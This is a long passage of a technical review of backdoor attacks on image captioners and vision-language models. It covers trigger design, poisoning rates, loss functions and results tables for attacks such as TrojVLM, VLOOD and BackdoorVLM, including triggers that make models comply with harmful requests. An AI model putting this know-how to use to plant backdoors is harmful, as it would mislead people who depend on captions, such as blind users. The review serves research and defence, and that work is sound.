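Fan and colleagues adjusted the trigger pattern against an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object and names it, until the detector labeled a dog with the pattern on it as a cat. The triggered dog's features then already resemble a cat's, so the captioner has less to learn. When they instead trained the captioner to associate a random pattern with the target noun, its normal captions got worse.

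They placed the trigger at the centre of the object's box, so that it affects the features of the dog and not those of the grass or the ball. They also left out photographs in which two objects overlap heavily, because the centre of one object's box may lie on the other object, as when a person is holding a large doll.

Finally, they put both versions of each photograph into the training set, the triggered one with the altered caption and the clean one with the original. Suppose that the captions are "A man sits on the chair" and "A dog sits on the chair", and write $I$ for the clean photograph and $I'$ for the triggered one. Training then raises both

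$$\log p(\text{man} \mid I, \text{a}) \quad\text{and}\quad \log p(\text{dog} \mid I', \text{a})$$

The two pictures differ only in the trigger, and the word before the noun is the same in both captions, so the model can get both nouns right only by using the trigger. The rest of the words are the same in both captions, so letting the trigger influence them would not make the model more accurate.

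Fan and colleagues compared adding the pairs with adding only the triggered versions. On both Flickr datasets, the pairs raised the success rate considerably and usually improved the captions for clean images. They attribute the better captions partly to the extra clean data. That data could also explain some of the higher success rate, since they report no comparison with an equal number of unrelated clean photographs.

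### Results and what they depend on

| Photographs | Captioner | Noun changed | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | BLEU-4, clean model → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | ResNet-50 | dog → cat | 5% | 84.6% | 0.219 → 0.210 |
| Flickr8k | ResNet-101 | dog → cat | 5% | 85.7% | 0.221 → 0.216 |
| Flickr30k | ResNet-50 | person → toothbrush | 5% | 81.2% | 0.231 → 0.218 |
| Flickr30k | ResNet-101 | person → toothbrush | 5% | 84.6% | 0.233 → 0.210 |
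| COCO | ResNet-101 | dog → cat | 2.1% | 87.1% | 0.279 → 0.261 |
| COCO | Unified VLP | dog → cat | 2.1% | 89.5% | 0.366 → 0.332 |
| COCO | ViT-GPT2 | dog → cat | 2.1% | 86.3% | 0.389 → 0.364 |

The captioners named after ResNet image networks have the older recurrent design, while Unified VLP and ViT-GPT2 are based on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The newer design gave no protection. The attack poisoned a smaller share of COCO than of Flickr8k (2.1% versus 5%), but this was more photographs because COCO is much larger.

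The fourth row is doubtful because its success rate and all three quality scores, including a CIDEr of 0.538, are identical to those in the first row. The other captioner tested on Flickr30k had a CIDEr of only 0.452. Somebody probably copied the numbers into the wrong row. Leaving out the fourth row doesn't change the range of success rates on the Flickr datasets, which is 81.2% to 85.7%.

The losses on clean images are small but not always negligible. BLEU-4 fell by 2% of its original value in the second row and by 9% for Unified VLP. CIDEr fell by 2% to 6%.

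Position mattered far more than anything else Fan and colleagues varied. Moving the trigger from the centre of the dog's box to the bottom right corner cut the success rate on Flickr8k from 85.7% to 51.2%, and moving it to the top left corner cut it to 45.8%. The corners of a box often contain background, so a trigger there doesn't change the dog's features much. Even if these tests used only about 63 images, as other Flickr8k results in the paper suggest, a drop of 34 points is far too large to be chance, though the 5-point gap between the two corners could be.

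Larger triggers also succeeded more often. At the same poisoning rate on Flickr8k, an 8-by-8-pixel trigger succeeded 66.7% of the time and a 32-by-32-pixel trigger 93.7%. Doubling the poisoning rate to 10% raised the smaller trigger's success rate to 80.9%, so an attacker can partly make up for a smaller trigger with more poisoned data. Triangular and circular triggers worked as well as square ones. Triggers adjusted against two other object detectors also worked as well, at 85.9% and 87.4%, which supports the assumption that the attacker does not need to know the victim's model.

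Fan and colleagues give no success rate for a clean captioner on the triggered photographs, so the trigger alone may account for some of the changed nouns. They report quality scores only for clean images, so the only evidence that the rest of the caption stays accurate on triggered images is a few published examples. In one of them, "A brown dog is playing with a sprinkle" became "A brown cat is jumping up to catch a sprinkle", which still suits the picture but changes more than the noun.

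Fan and colleagues also report that several existing defences failed to detect or remove the backdoor. But the choice of nouns limits how well it can be hidden. They concede that "a toothbrush is running" makes no sense, and a reader would notice such an odd caption without the help of software.

### Why earlier attacks failed at this task

Fan and colleagues tried five older methods on the one-noun task with Flickr8k and a poisoning rate of 5%. They put each trigger at the centre of the object and changed the noun in the caption:

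| Method | Attack success rate | BLEU-4 on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 0.221 |
| BadNets (plain patch) | 0.65% | 0.065 |
| Kwon and Lee | 4.61% | 0.137 |
| Reflection (a faint reflection over the image) | 5.19% | 0.189 |
| WaNet (a slight warping of the image) | 6.45% | 0.193 |
| Li and colleagues | 8.72% | 0.176 |

Their explanation is that the model could not match the new noun to a part of the image. The plain patch fits this explanation best, since it hardly ever produced the target and ruined the captions for clean images.

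Despite these figures, the older methods can work well at what they were designed for. Li and colleagues' noise succeeded on 94.64% of images from the same dataset when the target was a whole sentence and 30% of the data carried the noise. In that setting, it does not matter which object the trigger is on, because every word of the caption depends only on the trigger.

The table is not a fair test of the one-noun task either. The two nouns in it are "person" and "dog", while Fan and colleagues' own results on Flickr8k are for "dog" and "cat", which look more alike and occur in similar sentences. Their method can probably handle dissimilar nouns, since they changed "person" to "toothbrush" on Flickr30k with a success rate above 80%, but they give no result for the task in the table.

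A later attack suggests that the training data mattered more than the trigger. In *TokenSwap*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to swap the subject and object of a sentence when an image carries a trigger. One model wrote that kangaroos were petting a woman. Like Fan and colleagues, they trained on poisoned examples together with their clean counterparts. With that data, a plain patch trigger and ordinary training, the attack on BLIP-2 succeeded on 81.25% of Flickr8k images.

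Zhang and colleagues raised this to 91.41% by giving the exchanged words more weight in the loss. If the model currently assigns the probability $p$ to an exchanged word, the weight is

$$w = 1 + \alpha(1-p)^{\gamma}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are positive settings, and every other word has a weight of 1. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, for example, an exchanged word with a probability of 0.1 counts 2.8 times as much as an ordinary word, and one with a probability of 0.9 counts 1.2 times. This deals directly with the problem that a small change to a caption makes up little of the total error, but only a training-level attacker can use it.

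Other published attacks, adapted to the same task and data, had success rates ranging from zero for two methods to just over 80%. Nearly all the rates fit a test set of 128 images. If that was its size, two of the best methods, MABA at 79.69% and TrojVLM at 80.47%, were within two images of the plain patch. So here too, methods built for fixed targets did badly or gained nothing over the plain patch on a task they weren't designed for.

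The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to show why the plain patch's success rate rose from under 1% to over 80%. Zhang and colleagues used a much larger model and a default poisoning rate ten times as high, and swapping two words already in the caption may be easier than introducing a new one. Still, their result makes it unlikely that a plain patch is inherently unable to control a single word. *BackdoorVLM* found that in more recent vision-language models, substituting one concept for another is still generally harder than forcing a fixed output.

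### What one wrong noun means for someone who relies on the caption

A reader who can see the photograph notices if the caption calls a dog a cat, but many people use captions because they can't see the photograph. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, report on a 2025 American Foundation for the Blind survey in which 79% of blind and low-vision participants used AI descriptions of images. Of these users, 51% did so at least once a day, and 76% used them for details of objects, such as what is in a can, where the noun is the information they need.

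Mistakes had hurt 21% of the blind and low-vision users, compared with 9% of sighted ones. One respondent asked for the directions on a tube of skin medication and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. Hanuschock and Silverman quote this person as relieved that the error was obvious. The caption "You are under attack" would also be obvious, because few people would mistake it for a description of the image, though it would still leave the reader without one.

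A single wrong noun gives little warning when the rest of the caption is fluent and accurate. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) point out that such small errors are especially hard to detect without sight. They give the example of a model describing a cleaning product as shampoo, which is an ordinary error rather than an attack. Blind people do recognise an accordion in a kitchen as a probable mistake, but an attacker can avoid this by choosing a noun that fits the context.

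Studies of ordinary errors suggest that many substitutions would go unnoticed. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), blind and low-vision participants used a prototype that recognised common foods such as canned goods and bags of chips, and they identified only half of the errors, even after several attempts. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) found that participants often blamed their own camera angle or lighting for small mistakes, though one said they would not fully trust AI about medicine. In an older study, *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, participants invented details to reconcile a wrong caption with its context. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, participants were more likely to suspect the caption when its wording stressed that it might be wrong.

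None of these studies involved a backdoor, and the published attack would not work for every use of captions. Fan and colleagues added their trigger to image files but did not print and photograph it, so their results don't show that a sticker on a can would work. The more direct risk is with pictures that somebody else supplies, such as product photographs in an online shop or images on social media, where the attacker can alter the file.

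Many blind users already put the same picture through several apps and compare the answers, which could help against this attack. Chen and colleagues automated the comparison by asking three models for three descriptions each and pointing out where they disagreed. In a test, 15 blind and low-vision people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims this way as with a single description. A backdoored captioner would probably produce "cat" all three times, but comparing its answers with those of models from other providers would expose the substitution, unless those models share the backdoor or the trigger's resemblance to a cat also misleads them.

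## Inserting chosen text into an accurate caption

An attacker may want a caption to describe the picture accurately and also carry a message, such as an insult or the address of a fraudulent website. Lyu and colleagues designed TrojVLM to do this. When an image contains the trigger, the backdoored model is meant to describe it as usual but include the attacker's text, so that deleting the text would leave an ordinary caption. Their three target texts were the word "banana", the sentence "i have successfully attacked this model, lol" and an invented web address. Anyone who reads the caption can see the message, and a filter can look for it, which is one reason Tran and Nguyen made their targets depend on the image.

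### How TrojVLM trains the model

In BLIP-2, the main model in these experiments, a network called the Q-Former connects the image encoder to the language model. It condenses the encoder's features into 32 vectors (lists of numbers). In this training-level attack, Lyu and colleagues added the backdoor to their fine-tuned BLIP-2 by training only the Q-Former, leaving the image encoder and language model unchanged.

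By default, they poisoned 10% of the training examples. The trigger was a 20-by-20-pixel patch in the upper left corner, covering less than 0.8% of the image. They inserted the target text at a random position in every caption of each poisoned photograph.

Inserting the target at a random position makes the next word harder to predict. A ten-word caption has eleven places where the target could begin, and even a perfect model could only learn the probability that it begins at each one. That probability is 1 in 11 before the first word and, if the target has not yet appeared, 1 in 2 before the last word. Once the target begins, the rest of it is easy to predict, but the model then has to resume a sentence it left several words earlier.

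Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) object in *BadToken* that inserting text at a random position can disrupt the sentence. Their attack instead adds the text at a fixed position, such as the end. On 100 COCO photographs, the backdoored LLaVA-1.5 added each of five texts at least 99% of the time.

TrojVLM uses two losses. The first is the usual next-word loss, averaged separately over the clean and the poisoned examples:

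$$\mathcal{L}_{LM} = \mathcal{L}_{LM}^{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{LM}^{\text{poisoned}}$$

Averaging over the clean and poisoned examples separately gives the two groups equal total weight. If 10% of the data is poisoned, each poisoned example counts nine times as much as a clean one. An attacker who can only change the training data could not arrange this weighting.

Lyu and colleagues found that, with this loss alone, the model sometimes produced captions that were unrelated to the picture, repeated the target text or contained nonsense such as "eating a spoon". They argue that the inserted text breaks the normal associations between neighbouring words and that the fine-tuning data is too limited to restore them.

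The second loss is meant to prevent this. It uses embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model, which tend to be similar for related words. If $\hat e_i$ is the embedding that the model predicts for the $i$-th of $N$ words and $e_i$ the embedding of the correct word, the loss for one caption is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(\hat e_i, e_i)$$

The training averages this second loss over clean and poisoned examples in the same way and adds it to the first. The first loss depends only on the probability of the correct word. If that word is "dog", the first loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "puppy" or "spoon". The second loss should be lower for "puppy", so it penalizes unrelated words more than words with similar meanings.

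For a poisoned example, though, the "correct" words include the attacker's text. Neither loss compares the output with the original caption, so the second loss can protect the description only indirectly.

### Why a triggered image can score higher

The table gives the results for BLIP-2 on two datasets, again after deleting the target text from the captions of triggered images.

| Dataset | Target | BLEU-4, clean → triggered | METEOR, clean → triggered | Attack success rate |
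|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | word | 37.5 → 37.1 | 31.1 → 31.1 | 97.6% |
| Flickr8k | sentence | 36.3 → 38.8 | 31.4 → 30.5 | 97.9% |
| Flickr8k | web address | 37.5 → 38.9 | 31.0 → 30.4 | 98.8% |
| Flickr30k | word | 35.8 → 35.4 | 29.7 → 29.3 | 99.2% |
| Flickr30k | sentence | 35.4 → 39.2 | 29.4 → 28.1 | 99.6% |
| Flickr30k | web address | 35.8 → 37.9 | 29.3 → 28.7 | 99.6% |

With the two longer targets, BLEU-4 rises and METEOR falls, probably because the model describes the picture more briefly. The results for the one-word target, "banana", support this explanation. One extra word leaves the model about as much room to describe the picture as before, and BLEU-4 falls slightly on both datasets. If the trigger itself improved the captions, BLEU-4 should rise with this target too.

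MiniGPT-4, another vision-language model, showed the same pattern. The sentence raised its BLEU-4 by 2.9 points and lowered METEOR by 0.6, while "banana" barely changed either. For InstructBLIP, however, both scores fell with all three targets, so its captions of triggered images were probably slightly worse.

One row of the COCO results is doubtful. The four scores for "banana" on clean images are identical to the four for the sentence on triggered images, probably because of a copying error. Lyu's doctoral thesis, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), reprints these numbers.

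The patch's position had little effect on the success rate, which was between 97.9% and 99.9% on Flickr8k for six choices of position, including a random one. Position mattered far more in Fan and colleagues' noun-swapping attack. The word inserted here, "banana", does not refer to anything in the picture, so the model doesn't need to connect it with a particular object. The patch's size had more effect than its position. The success rate was 66.4% with a patch 5 pixels wide, 83.1% with 10 pixels and 100% with 30.

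### How much the second loss contributes

Lyu and colleagues compared TrojVLM with older attacks on triggered Flickr8k images. The table also includes TrojVLM trained without the second loss.

| Attack | Attack success rate | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 100% | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Shadowcast | 100% | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| AnyDoor | 99.9% | 34.1 | 90.7 |
| BadNets (plain patch) | 98.0% | 34.4 | 101.5 |
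| Dynamic | 98.0% | 37.9 | 111.5 |
| TrojVLM, first loss only | 97.9% | 36.5 | 108.4 |
| TrojVLM | 97.9% | 38.8 | 114.3 |

The attacks with the highest success rates produce the worst captions, but captions don't get steadily worse as success rates rise. The plain patch and TrojVLM differ by one success on the test set of 1,000 photographs. The results for Blended and Shadowcast differ from the rest because their triggers cover the whole image.

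These two attacks probably made the model write the same caption for every triggered image. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested both attacks on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. All four backdoored models had the same scores on triggered Flickr8k images: 7.8 for BLEU-4, 9.8 for METEOR, 29.9 for ROUGE-L and 6.9 for CIDEr. Four models that still described the images would be very unlikely to have identical scores.

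TrojVLM's BLEU-4 is 4.4 points higher than the plain patch's. Removing the second loss lowers BLEU-4 by 2.3 points without reducing attack success, so this loss explains about half of the advantage. It explains a similar share of the CIDEr advantage, 5.9 of 12.8 points. Something else must explain the rest, perhaps the extra weight on poisoned examples, but the experiments don't isolate that effect. The patch's colour is probably not the cause, because TrojVLM worked about equally well with black, white and red patches.

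On Flickr8k, TrojVLM beats Dynamic by only 0.9 points of BLEU-4, and it would be behind without the second loss. With the other two targets on Flickr8k, removing that loss lowered BLEU-4 by 1.4 and 1.6 points and the success rate by about 1.5 percentage points. On Flickr30k, TrojVLM leads Dynamic by 6.1 points of BLEU-4, but Lyu and colleagues did not test the effect of the second loss there.

Even the 5.9-point gain in CIDEr is less certain than it looks. The plain patch scored 101.5 on triggered Flickr8k images in this comparison and 109.6 in the 2025 paper, which had several of the same authors. The target text and training data were different, but an eight-point difference in the baseline still makes a 5.9-point gain hard to interpret.

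Yuan and colleagues instead measured the damage by comparing each model's caption of a triggered image with its caption of the clean one. This avoids human references and their particular style, but the similarity score still needs to be reported with a success rate. When they tried to add a web address to LLaVA's captions, BadToken succeeded every time, with a similarity of 0.82. An older attack, BadEncoder, had a higher similarity, 0.90, because it never succeeded and left the captions almost unchanged.

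### Where the trigger is represented

Lyu and colleagues trained only the Q-Former in TrojVLM, so the backdoor must be there. The image encoder is unchanged and computes the same features for a triggered image as it would in a clean model. Those features reflect the patch, as they may reflect any visible detail. The language model is also unchanged, so the Q-Former must respond to the patch by sending vectors that make that model write the attacker's text.

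Lyu and colleagues tested how much of the image the attack requires. They kept only the 1% of image tokens (the encoder's feature vectors for small regions of the picture) that contained the trigger, and set the others to zero. In their example, the model wrote the target sentence followed by "a man wearing a white shirt and black pants". When they set every token to zero, it wrote only the description. The description therefore didn't depend on the picture, and the few trigger tokens were enough to produce the target sentence.

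They say the success rate remained high in this test but give no figure. The test also doesn't establish that only those tokens represent the trigger. This type of image encoder mixes information between regions, so other tokens may carry traces of the patch. Removing the trigger's tokens and keeping the rest would have tested this.

Lyu and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. In a photograph of three plates, three of the Q-Former's 32 vectors each depended mainly on one plate. A fourth depended on a broad area that included the trigger. For another triggered image, the map highlighted the trigger patch and the objects relevant to the question. These results suggest how the model can insert the text and still describe the scene, but they come from only a few published examples.

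A backdoor with a fixed answer can affect attention more drastically. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, trained LLaVA and InternVL to answer "Backdoor Attack!" whenever the image had a small black square at its centre. In some layers of the language model, attention to the image then concentrated on the square. They measured this by the entropy

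$$H = -\sum_{t} A_t \log A_t$$

where $A_t$ is the share of attention on image token $t$. LLaVA has 576 such tokens. If the attention is spread evenly over all of them, $H$ is about 6.4, and if it is spread over only four, $H$ is about 1.4. A model with a fixed answer can ignore everything except the trigger, whereas TrojVLM needs the rest of the picture for the caption. The two studies used different methods on different parts of the models, so they don't establish whether inserted text would leave a similar trace in the language model's attention.

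*Under the Skin* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which the image encoder is unaltered and the language model has been trained to respond to a trigger word. The backdoor activates if the word's vector appears anywhere in the input, even if it came from an image, because the language model processes vectors from images and words in the same way, as in TrojVLM. An attacker can therefore look for an image that the encoder turns into that vector.

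Other results conflict on whether the image encoder has to change. When Yuan and colleagues kept LLaVA's encoder fixed, their success rate for adding text fell from 100% to 48%. But Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, trained only LLaVA's connecting layer, and AnyDoor still succeeded on every image in three captioning datasets. The plain patch succeeded on 99.6% of Flickr8k images but only 55.5% of COCO images. Fixing the encoder evidently does not protect against these attacks in general, and its effect depends on the trigger and the training data. For a plain patch, *BackdoorVLM* reports higher success rates when training includes the connecting layer and the language model.

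Shen and colleagues also passed triggered images through an autoencoder before captioning them. This sharply reduced the success rates of all the attacks that put triggers in the pixels, probably because the rebuilt images had lost the details that the connecting layer responds to.

### Attacking without the original training data

TrojVLM assumes the attacker has all the data used to fine-tune the model. VLOOD, a 2025 attack by Lyu and colleagues, assumes the attacker has a finished model but not its data, and uses 3,000 public image-text pairs plus a triggered copy of each. The target text is "bad model with backdoor injection". When Lyu and colleagues asked a backdoored model what firefighters work on, it answered "Fire bad model with backdoor injection hydrant".

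The experiments simulated the missing data by training on COCO and testing on the two Flickr datasets, or training on Flickr8k and testing on COCO. This is a mild change because all three datasets contain photographs of everyday scenes with short descriptions, and COCO's photographs also came from Flickr. Medical or satellite images would be a harder test.

VLOOD has three additions to ordinary training. The first uses the original model as a substitute for the missing data. For each clean example, it compares the probabilities $F(w)$ that the original model gives to each possible next word $w$ with the backdoored model's probabilities $\tilde F(w)$:

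$$\mathcal{L}_{CKP} = \sum_{w} F(w)\,\log\frac{F(w)}{\tilde F(w)}$$

This loss is zero when the two models agree.

The second addition has a similar purpose to TrojVLM's cosine loss but applies only to poisoned examples. It takes the average distance $S$ between the predicted and correct embeddings, adding up the absolute differences of their numbers, and converts it into a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CCP} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-S}}$$

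This curve's slope falls from about 0.2 at $S = 1$ to about 0.00005 at $S = 10$, so the loss can guide training only when the distance is already small.

The third addition is a weight $\lambda$ that changes during training:

$$(1-\lambda)\big(\mathcal{L}_{LM}^{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{CKP}\big) + \lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_{LM}^{\text{poisoned}} + \mathcal{L}_{CCP}\big)$$

If the model does better on clean examples than on poisoned ones, $\lambda$ increases, giving the poisoned examples more influence. If it does worse on clean examples, $\lambda$ decreases.

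Lyu and colleagues tested each addition on Flickr8k:

| Training | False trigger rate | CIDEr, clean images | Attack success rate | CIDEr, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word loss only | 62.7% | 111.9 | 99.9% | 111.4 |
| With agreement with the original model | 0% | 114.0 | 0% | 111.6 |
| With embedding distance | 85.2% | 107.6 | 99.9% | 109.5 |
| With changing weights | 0% | 104.0 | 99.9% | 109.7 |
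| All three (VLOOD) | 0% | 115.0 | 99.9% | 110.7 |

Forcing the model to agree with the original on clean images prevented the backdoor from forming. The changing weights stopped the false triggers and still let the backdoor form, but made captions of clean images worse. Only the full combination produced a working backdoor, no false triggers and good captions of clean images.

Lyu and colleagues' Flickr8k results do not support their claim that VLOOD greatly improves the descriptions of triggered images. CIDEr on these images was 110.7 with VLOOD, slightly lower than the 111.4 with ordinary training. VLOOD's benefit was on clean images. On COCO, VLOOD did improve on older attacks, with a CIDEr of 122.1 for triggered images, compared with 115.0 for the best older attack.

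It is unclear how badly a model given ordinary training behaves on clean images, because the false trigger rate conflicts with the caption scores, as it did with the accuracy scores for Dynamic. Lyu and colleagues again say that they left the target text in these captions. Inserting five words into the middle of a perfect ten-word caption lowers its BLEU-4 from 1 to about 0.49. A model that did this to 62.7% of clean images should score far below a clean model, but the reported BLEU-4 values are 36.4 and 36.9. In their main comparison, a plain patch on the same dataset causes no false triggers but has a BLEU-4 of only 22.0. Both results suggest that simple training on unfamiliar data harms the model's ordinary behaviour, but the kind of harm differs.

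On clean images, VLOOD scored 3.1 CIDEr points higher than ordinary training, but this gain is also small compared with the variation among VLOOD's own results. Across 24 combinations of trigger size and position, its CIDEr on clean images ranged from 104.2 to 113.8. The combination that matches the main experiment scored 111.5, compared with 115.0 in the main experiment itself.

Lyu and colleagues want to preserve what they call "conceptual consistency". They measured it mainly with the usual caption scores, but also asked GPT-4 whether the backdoored model's text was similar to a clean model's. Their instructions allowed a "yes" if one text contained even part of the other's meaning. For triggered images, the share of "yes" answers was 92% for VLOOD and 90% for the plain patch. For clean images, the shares were 90% and 43%, so VLOOD's advantage is again on clean images. They don't report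 how many captions were judged, and the two-point difference on triggered images could easily be chance.

The protection was weaker for questions about images. On clean OK-VQA images, the accuracy score fell from 45.0 to 39.4, slightly below the Blended attack's 40.3. On VQAv2, it fell from 66.1 to 60.9, but VLOOD still did better than the older attacks.

VLOOD assumes a more realistic attacker than TrojVLM does and adds a way to limit false triggers. Its tests do not include TrojVLM, so it is unknown whether TrojVLM's simpler losses would also work with unfamiliar data.

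Shen and colleagues later tried VLOOD on LLaVA, in a setting where the attacker does have the training data. It succeeded on at least 98.8% of images in each of the three captioning datasets. Its CIDEr score on Flickr8k, 101.5, was the highest of six attacks. On COCO its score was the lowest, at 108.3, compared with 134.8 for a plain patch and 137.8 for a clean model.

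## Which triggers and targets work in recent vision-language models

TrojVLM and VLOOD both use an image trigger to insert text. *BackdoorVLM* makes a wider comparison, testing 12 data-level attacks with up to five targets on the same two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the researchers added about 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%. They trained the language model and the connecting layer but left the image encoder unchanged.

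The five targets are a fixed refusal, text added after a normal answer, compliance with harmful requests, the word "banana" in place of "car", and answers given as if the picture were the Mona Lisa.

### Text and image triggers at 1% poisoning

The simplest text trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic", placed anywhere in the prompt. Another was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." at the end of the prompt. The image triggers included a 30-by-30-pixel patch of random noise at a random position and a picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole photograph at 20% strength. The table gives the attack success rates for four of the targets.

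| Trigger | Model | Refusal | Added text | "Banana" for "car" | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | LLaVA | 100% | 100% | 73.0% | 98.4% |
| Word | Qwen | 99.9% | 100% | 77.5% | 99.0% |
| Sentence | LLaVA | 100% | 100% | 53.1% | 99.7% |
| Sentence | Qwen | 100% | 99.6% | 18.2% | 99.6% |
| Small patch | LLaVA | 0% | 0% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| Small patch | Qwen | 5.2% | 0% | 19.9% | 3.0% |
| Blended picture | LLaVA | 97.3% | 93.5% | 70.2% | 93.8% |
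| Blended picture | Qwen | 64.3% | 29.9% | 36.3% | 72.2% |

Text triggers also bypassed both models' safety rules at least 99.7% of the time. They work well probably because a rare word gives the language model the same input every time and almost never occurs in ordinary prompts. But somebody has to put the word into the prompt, so an attacker who can only supply a photograph for someone else to caption needs an image trigger, even though it is harder to train.

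The patch's success rates of 17.1% and 19.9% for "banana" overstate its effect, because the LLaVA model also wrote "banana" for 11.2% of clean inputs and the Qwen model for 7.9%. When the trigger was the word instead, neither model wrote "banana" for any clean input. A model that cannot detect the patch cannot distinguish training questions about cars whose answers contain "car" from similar ones whose answers contain "banana", so it sometimes writes "banana" at random. This makes the failed backdoor easier to notice on clean inputs than a working one.

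### Why the small patch failed

Patches worked well in earlier captioners, but those attacks gave the poisoned examples far more influence. Li and colleagues poisoned 30% of their training data. TrojVLM poisoned 10% and weighted the loss so that these examples counted for half of the total, about fifty times their share in *BackdoorVLM*. In *BackdoorVLM*, LLaVA went through its training data twice in batches of 128, and a typical batch contained only one or two poisoned examples.

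With 5% poisoning, LLaVA refused about 99% of the time when the image contained the patch, and 99.9% when the researchers also trained the image encoder. The success rate of a faint wave pattern rose just as sharply, from 0% at 1% poisoning to 98.8% at 5%. *BackdoorVLM* attributes the pattern's failure at 1% to the models' robustness against this kind of trigger, but the result at 5% suggests that the cause was mainly too few poisoned examples. Training for up to five passes also made the patch more effective at 1% poisoning, though not reliably when the target was "banana" or the Mona Lisa.

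The patch's random position in *BackdoorVLM* probably made it harder to learn. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also used a patch 30 pixels wide, but always placed it in the upper left corner. LLaVA learned to give a fixed answer to 100% of triggered images when 1% of the 3,000 training examples were poisoned, and to none when 0.1% were. Thirty poisoned examples were therefore enough in this experiment, whereas 200 were too few in *BackdoorVLM*.

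LLaVA's encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel picture into a grid of squares 14 pixels wide. The grid always cuts a patch in the corner along the same lines, but it can cut a randomly placed patch in 14 × 14, or 196, different ways, so the encoder may produce more varied features for the randomly placed patch. A blended picture avoids this variation because it changes every square in the same way each time, and the model can respond to any part of it.

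Besides placing the trigger differently, Zhang and colleagues trained only the connecting layer and used only questions from one dataset. Still, a small patch worked at 1% poisoning in their study, so the 0% in *BackdoorVLM* does not establish a minimum poisoning rate for small patches in general.

### Triggers that combine a word and an image

Four of the attacks in *BackdoorVLM* used a joint trigger, with one part in the prompt and the other in the image. The backdoored models responded mostly to the text. After training with "BadMagic" and the noise patch together, LLaVA always refused when given only the word and never when given only the patch. Across all four attacks, both models and every target, the image part alone succeeded at most 11.2% of the time.

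Nothing in the training data discouraged this. The word never appeared without the patch, so a model that ignored the patch made no additional errors. The researchers therefore added examples that contained only one part of the trigger and had normal answers. The results for refusals were:

| Model and trigger | Word or characters alone | Both parts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, noise patch | 79.1% | 81.7% |
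| LLaVA, VL-Trojan | 9.3% | 98.8% |
| Qwen, noise patch | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| Qwen, VL-Trojan | 5.8% | 98.4% |

The VL-Trojan attack adjusts the patch and a short string of characters before training. The patch gives triggered images features that are similar to one another but different from those of clean images.

*BackdoorVLM* concludes that text still dominates and that using the image part effectively remains an open problem. This fits the first row well, but in the other three the model usually required both parts of the trigger. A joint trigger can evidently work if the training data includes counterexamples and the model can detect the image part.

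On Qwen, the noise patch alone had produced refusals only 5.2% of the time at the same poisoning rate, but here its presence raised the refusal rate from 9.8% to 93.6%. Qwen's unchanged encoder must therefore preserve some information about the patch. Pairs of examples that differed only in the trigger probably taught the model to use that information, as in Fan and colleagues' attack on single nouns.

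### Which part of the model the attacker trains

The researchers also trained different parts of LLaVA on data with 5% poisoning, using the noise patch as the trigger:

| Trained part | Refusal | Added text | "Banana" for "car" | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and connecting layer | 99.3% | 95.5% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
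| All three | 99.9% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

Training any part of the model was enough to produce a refusal. Training the encoder, which can change the features of the photograph itself, helped make LLaVA describe the Mona Lisa. When the goal was to change one noun, it helped more to train the language model, which chooses the words.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. *BackdoorVLM* appears to report the third row's experiment a second time, with success rates six to seven points higher than in the table (71.7% for "banana" and 65.4% for the Mona Lisa).

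The training method also mattered. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training small additions to the weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Applying it to the language model and connecting layer raised success to 82.3% for "banana" and 93.6% for the Mona Lisa. But when the researchers applied it to all parts of the model, "banana" appeared in only 21.1% of triggered answers and in 12.8% of clean ones. They note that each strategy may need its own training settings, so the table does not give a fixed ranking of the parts.

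### Why changing one concept is hardest

With "BadMagic" in the prompt, LLaVA refused 100% of the time when the target was a refusal, but wrote "banana" only 73.0% of the time when that was the target. Since LLaVA could detect the trigger reliably, missed triggers alone don't explain the low success rates for "banana".

A refusal is always the same sentence, but to substitute a concept, the model has to write a different sentence for each picture and replace "car" with "banana" exactly where both the image and the sentence make "car" likely. One published output reads "The banana is stopped at a traffic light." The changed word also contributes little to the total training error, a difficulty that Fan and colleagues also faced. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% helped the blended-picture trigger only moderately, increasing its success in LLaVA from 70.2% to 77.8%.

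The choice of concepts probably makes the task even harder. Shadowcast was designed for related concepts, and it never made either model describe cars as bananas. In a separate experiment, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) used Shadowcast to make LLaVA describe golden retrievers as cats, and succeeded 86% of the time.

The easiest targets to train are therefore also the easiest to notice in the output. Tran and Nguyen argue that, because few defences exist for these models, researchers have overestimated how hard current attacks are to detect.

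### Encoding every triggered image as the same picture

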